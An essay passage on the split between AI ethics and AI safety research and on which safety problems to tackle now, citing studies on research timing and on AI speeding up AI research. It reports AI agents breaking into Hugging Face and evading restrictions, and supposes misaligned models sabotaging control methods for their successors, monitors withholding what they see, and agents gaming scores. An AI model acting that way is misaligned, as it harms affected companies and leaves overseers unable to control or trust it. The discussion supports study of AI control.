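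Other proposals try to get the two groups to cooperate. Baum suggested a different division, between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society, which would put presentists and futurists mostly on the same side. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about biological weapons could both want outside auditors to have access to AI models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose definition of safety covers both kinds of work, would judge each project on its merits and include both kinds of researcher in political discussions.

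These proposals work best for laws and shared tools, because one audit requirement can serve both purposes. They are less useful for dividing a budget, because two people can agree that auditors should have access and still disagree about what the auditors should look for first.

### Where they compete

Research on present harms and research on future catastrophes compete most obviously for money, compute and researchers' time, even when one foundation supports both. Swoboda and colleagues generally doubt that existential risk is a distraction from present harms, but they accept that there may be real trade-offs. A developer concerned about bias might pay to remove prejudiced and abusive text from its training data. Someone who mainly fears that an advanced system will pursue its own goals might expect this to achieve very little.

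Even when researchers agree about the general problem, they have to choose test cases. Suppose a team has developed a method for detecting unusual inputs and has time for one serious trial. It could use scans from several hospitals or records of AI agents behaving strangely. Either trial would produce a paper on anomaly detection, and both would get the same ticks in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. But the first would produce thresholds, data and software that a hospital could use, while the second would help a company supervise its agents. Similarly, one researcher might use a tool for examining a model's internals to find out whether a lending model takes race into account, while another might use it to look for hidden goals.

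AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to classify 2,874 as safety alone, 2,959 as ethics alone, and 609 as both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with about half if they had chosen collaborators at random. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

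The separation is less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests, because half of those authors had published on both subjects, at least by the keyword test. The paper counts are also a little reassuring about competition, since it would be surprising to find as many papers on ethics as on safety if safety had been depriving ethics of researchers. Ethics might still have grown faster without that competition.

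For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers on ethics and 1,780 on safety, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers built a real connection between the fields, while 32 were openly hostile to the other side. The divide is less serious than the 95.4% suggests, since a paper on a narrow technical method usually has no reason to discuss another field's priorities. But on problems that concern both fields, such as working out how a model reaches its decisions, the separation probably leads researchers to solve the same problems separately.

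### Has catastrophe taken over safety research?

The complaint that safety research neglects people alive today would be much stronger if most of that research were about extinction. In a 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested whether it is by examining what safety papers study. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that also mentioned words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

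They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and unusual data
2. lack of monitoring
3. badly specified systems
4. lack of control
5. unsafe exploration
6. deliberate attacks
7. changing conditions
8. undesirable behaviour

The few papers directly about existential risk were in the last and smallest group. The most common kind of research was developing and testing practical methods, such as classifiers that still work when some training labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research is much broader than its public image. They worry that presenting it as a project about extinction will put off researchers who could contribute, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

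The review shows convincingly that a lot of safety research deals with ordinary failures, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between work on present harms and work on future catastrophes. Searching for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data, and the databases leave out most company reports and the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length. The search also ended just before the rapid growth in safety papers at the leading conferences. Robustness to noise is also not what most presentists mean by justice, since research on present systems may do little for the people those systems treat unfairly.

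### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public attention more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

| Study | Date | Participants |
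|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

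Reading headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they saw.

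One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but a strong distracting effect on individual readers now looks unlikely.

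The experiments can't show how headlines affect institutions. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Five headlines are also much less exposure than several years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open how such stories affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

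Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that talk of extinction had distracted politicians from present harms, and mostly found none. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These cases disprove the idea that politicians always prefer distant risks, but they cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so a similar study by critics of that campaign would be useful.

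Talking about immediate harms may even help people who mainly fear catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If so, these warnings probably don't draw much public attention away from other issues, though they could still influence the smaller group who control budgets.

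### The distinction after the incidents of 2026

Until recently, most people would have put an AI system escaping its developer's control at the far end of all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI already existed, the harm was immediate and nobody doubted that it had happened. The incident differed from the catastrophes futurists fear only in extremity, since the agents harmed a company and not millions of people.

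The time scales of present harms and future catastrophes have also moved closer together. Experts in the Delphi study estimated about a one in five chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if no further precautions are taken. Even if that estimate is much too high, "long-term" is a poor description of a catastrophe that experts think could happen so soon.

The incidents change the expected-harm calculation mainly by making research easier to test. One influential paper in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. That work was theoretical, so a funder had no good way to estimate *r*. Researchers can now test control methods on agents that do evade restrictions. If a funder concluded from the results that a project would remove 1% of the risk instead of 0.1%, its value in the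 invented example would rise from 100 lives to 1,000, more than the hospital project's. The incidents are also some evidence about *p*, but much weaker evidence about *N*, because a break-in at one company does not show how bad a worse failure could get.

Research on controlling agents protects companies and their customers now and may reduce a larger danger later, so the people doing it no longer have to choose between addressing present harms and future catastrophes.

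Nothing similar has happened for discrimination or surveillance. Better control of agents does not help someone wrongly turned down by a lending model, and money spent on one problem is still unavailable for the other. Discrimination is also harder to notice. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system was involved. A funder who compares the two problems by counting reported incidents will therefore underestimate discrimination, and should pay for audits of lending, hiring and benefits systems before deciding which problem is larger.

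## Which problems should be worked on now, and which left for later?

An important problem may be better left for later, because in five years researchers may understand it much better or have tools that make it easy. But if they need the answer before then, they may have to start now, because some research takes years however many people work on it.

### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for waiting is that more distant dangers are harder to make out, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem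 anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by starting later.

Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort. Training stays useful for the rest of a career. An hour spent persuading people to join the field could produce a hundred hours of their work later, although a field that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so hiring ten times as many people does not make it go ten times as fast. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

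He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend more of the next decade on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for early projects that would show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

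This advice assumed a long wait for roughly human-level AI. In a survey that Ord cited, the median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. The decade he was planning for is now over, and researchers can already study agents that evade restrictions. Nearsightedness is therefore no longer much of a reason to delay work on risks from such agents, though it is still a good reason for caution about working now on dangers that only far more advanced systems would pose.

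### Preparing for more than one date

In a note added to the essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a further reason to do specific research early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, sets it out in full:

1. Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous.
2. If it happens soon, people will have done much less safety work by then than if it happens later.
3. Each extra unit of work on a problem usually adds less than the one before.

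So extra work does most good if the danger comes early, and this can outweigh the low probability of an early date.

An invented example with two possible dates shows the effect:

| | Danger in 5 years | Danger in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total safety work by then, in researcher-years | 500 | 10,000 |
| Probability divided by total work | 0.0004 | 0.00008 |

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work on it, so the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to one divided by the total. The last row uses this to compare the value of one more researcher-year for each date. Work aimed at the early date is five times as valuable, although that date is only a quarter as likely. It remains the better choice until the early total reaches 2,500 researcher-years, when the two totals have the same one-to-four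 ratio as the probabilities. A sensible field would therefore prepare for both dates, not just the more likely one.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that it would get a tenth of the total work. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case would do about three times as much good as extra work on the later one.

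Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which today's work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost decades later. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. The later case had received about three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on it would be about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

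The individual guesses varied so much that using the lowest one for every factor in his direct model gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and using the highest gives 153. The exercise gives good reason to take early dates seriously, but its estimate of how much weight they deserve is unreliable.

His "early" period, which ends in 2035, looks much more likely now than it did in 2015. If the two periods were equally likely and the other medians still held, early work would have an advantage of 15 to 1 in the direct model and 3 to 1 in the growth model. The real advantage is probably smaller, because far more people now study the systems that would matter if AI becomes dangerous soon.

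Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people neglect early dates for fear of looking silly. If someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance, it usually won't happen, and people will then think the chance was obviously zero.

### Google DeepMind's rule for deferring a risk

Arrival dates are hard to estimate, so a company might prefer to decide which problems to work on now based on what its systems could soon do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this.

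For most risks they recommend "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm, and fixing what goes wrong. They cite airline deregulation, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe, as a warning against premature rules. But a harm that would seriously damage humanity has to be prevented before it happens. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use theory to rule out that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

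Acting before a danger appears means acting on little evidence, and some of the research will prove unnecessary or unworkable. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Their compromise is to work now on severe risks if they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and to defer more speculative risks until there is better evidence that such capabilities are coming.

Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore treat deception by such systems and misuse by criminals as problems to work on now. They leave for later goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time, and new kinds of risk from superintelligence. Because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they also favour protections that a developer could quickly add to current training methods.

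The rule assumes approximate continuity, which means that if developers increase inputs such as compute and research effort fairly gradually, general capabilities should not make large sudden jumps. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models, discover which assumptions were wrong, and prepare for the next few generations rather than for every possible AI.

If the assumption fails, deferred risks could arrive before anyone has started work on them. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. The most useful protections would then be those that do not depend on knowing what a system can do, such as mathematical guarantees. They doubt that such methods will be ready in time but still consider formal methods and basic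 theory worth funding as long-term bets. Someone who thinks a jump is at all likely has a reason to start this work now, since it takes a long time and would be useless if it began after the jump. The same goes for problems with conceptual bottlenecks and for design choices that are hard to reverse.

Leaving a problem for later can also fail without a sudden jump in capability. Continuity limits how much capability rises for a given increase in inputs, but not how much it rises in a year. Suppose that clear warning signs appear one generation before a danger, and that researchers then need 12 months to develop a protection. If a new generation takes 24 months, they finish a year early. If progress doubles in speed, they finish just as the danger arrives. If it quadruples, people are exposed for six months, even though the steps between generations are no bigger than before.

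Shah and colleagues recognise that AI could speed up its own development and leave very little time to react. They respond that AI may have to take over more of the safety work. Deferring work on a risk therefore relies partly on automated safety research succeeding.

### When will safety cost the most?

A safety tax is the extra money, compute or time needed to make a system safe, or the performance lost in doing so, compared with building an equally useful system without the protection. The 20% compute overhead of OpenAI's monitoring system is one example. Even a company in a race may accept a low tax, but companies may need an agreement on pacing, or a law, before any of them will accept a high one.

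The tax probably changes as AI becomes more capable. It could plausibly peak when AI is somewhat better than people at most things but not yet vastly better.

Systems of roughly human ability would find it hard to threaten humanity. They would need money, allies and a lot of compute to gain power of their own, and a developer that looked for signs of trouble would have a good chance of spotting it. By the time systems are vastly superhuman, people and earlier AI systems may have learned how to build minds that reason safely by design, without expensive supervision. Systems between these two levels could be dangerous enough to need heavy protection while the methods for protecting against them are still new.

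Events in 2026 suggest that the early part of this account is slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's agents were far from generally superhuman when they broke into Hugging Face, though the break-in was well short of a catastrophe and companies can now afford to guard against such attacks. The later part assumes that knowledge carries over from one generation of AI to the next, but a new kind of AI could make old safety methods obsolete and raise the cost again.

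Even if the peak is some way off, safety work on today's systems cannot wait, because their dangers come before the peak and only today's researchers can deal with them. The expected peak is a reason to begin slow political work now. For example, a government that wants competing companies and countries to accept a large safety tax in 2029 may need to start negotiating years earlier.

### How much has AI sped up AI research?

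The newest reason to leave problems for later is that AI systems may soon do much of the research. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

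METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimates:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
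| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is the misleading figure.

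METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore a well-placed expert judgment with some public data behind it. It is still the most detailed outside look at the question so far, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential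 RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones still.)

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Crossing it is a warning about pace and does not mean that current models are about to cause a disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,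 though it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### The dispute over what caused it

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra explains this in three steps. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs, so if training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to

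√(labour × experiment compute),

so with no extra compute, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the current figure up to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

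Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies researchers' output by *K*, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, so the company benefits from giving them about *K* times as much compute. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined gain and compute for 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI.

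This depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute for experiments. If AI quadrupled the researchers' output but the company could only double their compute, AI's share of the combined gain would be 71%, or 57% of the whole acceleration. Dividing the credit is also somewhat artificial, since much of the extra compute would have been a waste of money without AI to think of experiments and write the code.

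The split between labour and compute matters more for policy. If compute accounted for nearly half of research progress, limits on R&D compute, such as the cap Dean and Larsen propose, would slow AI-driven research considerably. Tadepalli also concludes this. Cotra's tenfold figure would also be too high, because a company that triples both labour and compute progresses three times as fast without needing nine times the labour.

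Compute matters for safety teams as well. In Tadepalli's model, a team whose AI assistants make it ten times as productive works only about 3.5 times as fast if its compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if its compute also grows tenfold. So a safety team with the same assistants as a capability team but less compute could still fall behind.

### Does automation make waiting worthwhile?

If AI will soon make researchers ten times as productive, funders have some reason to save their money for later, but researchers don't have much reason to wait. Researchers can't save their working hours from 2026 the way a foundation can save a grant until 2029, so they can only choose what to work on now.

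Even for money, the answer depends on what everyone else will do. Suppose that a foundation can pay for one researcher-year now, or save the money and buy the equivalent of ten AI-assisted researcher-years in 2029. There is a 20% chance that dangerous systems arrive first, by which time the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work. In the other 80% of cases, the total by the time it matters will be *X*. If success again depends on the logarithm of total work, spending now is worth

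0.2/1,000 + 0.8/*X*,

while waiting is worth 8/*X*. Waiting is better if *X* is below 36,000 and worse if it is above. A foundation that expects an enormous amount of automated safety research therefore has less reason to save up for it, because its own contribution will be a drop in the ocean.

The calculation assumes that people can trust the automated research. If a model with bad goals works on the method for controlling its successor, it might leave a flaw that nobody notices. Even a well-meaning model might produce work that looks right to its reviewers but isn't. People therefore have to solve some safety problems, at least roughly, before they can hand the rest over to models.

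Companies differ on how much to focus on automating alignment research. Shah and colleagues describe it as the focus of OpenAI's approach, whereas they see automation as a way to speed up the research, not as its main aim.

### Which research will AI automate first?

Capability research has an advantage in automation because its results are easier to score. A model can try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that raise a benchmark score. Scoring whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested is much harder. METR's finding fits this, since it covers well-specified tasks and is weak evidence about work without clear answers. Safety research may also need something like philosophical judgment about which directions are safer, and models have often done better in subjects with definite answers. Companies also have commercial reasons to automate capability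 research first.

There are also reasons to expect safety research to keep up. Much of it consists of writing code, running experiments and analysing results, which the same AI agents can do for either kind of research. Some safety problems also have good scores, such as whether a monitor catches a planted attack or whether an interpretability method finds a hidden objective. As models become better judges, they may rely less on simple scores, which should reduce the advantage of capability research.

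The gap between capability and safety research could be widest when AI can do some kinds of research well but not others. While people still do most of the work, neither field can get very far ahead. Once AI can do every kind of research well, the balance will depend mainly on how much compute each kind gets. In between, AI might be superhuman at improving training methods but mediocre at finding flaws in a safety argument, which would raise the safety tax just when systems are becoming dangerous. The reverse is also possible, but it seems less likely without a deliberate effort.

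### What should people do in the meantime?

The best work to do now is work that automated research will depend on. Researchers need ways to check results they could not have produced themselves, possibly through debate between models, which Shah and colleagues include in their plans. They also need monitoring that still works if the AI monitor is itself misaligned and withholds what it sees. People will want both before they let thousands of agents do safety research.

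Turning vague safety problems into tasks with reliable scores is also worth doing early, since AI could then work on them as readily as it works on capability. A bad score would be worse than none, because agents would quickly optimise for it, so people need to test the score by trying to cheat it.

Some work takes a long time even with very capable AI assistants. A law has to get through a legislature, inspectors have to install equipment in data centres, and a study of how chatbots affect people over two years has to run for two years. These projects have the serial depth that Ord described, and AI shortens only parts of them. They should start before faster research makes them urgent.

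Large, well-specified jobs with no early deadline can wait. Labelling every internal feature of a model that its developer will retire next year is a poor use of scarce experts, although trying the method on a small part of the model may be worthwhile. Researchers can also put off detailed defences against abilities that nobody yet knows how to build, provided someone is watching for signs of those abilities and has estimated how long the defences would take to develop.

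Companies could also decide now how much AI labour safety research will get. While people do the research, a company can give safety a larger share of its staff than of its compute. Once AI agents do the research, compute largely determines how many of them there are. If a company has 10% of its researchers but 6% of its R&D compute on safety, safety's share of the research would then drift towards 6%, even if nobody decided to cut it.
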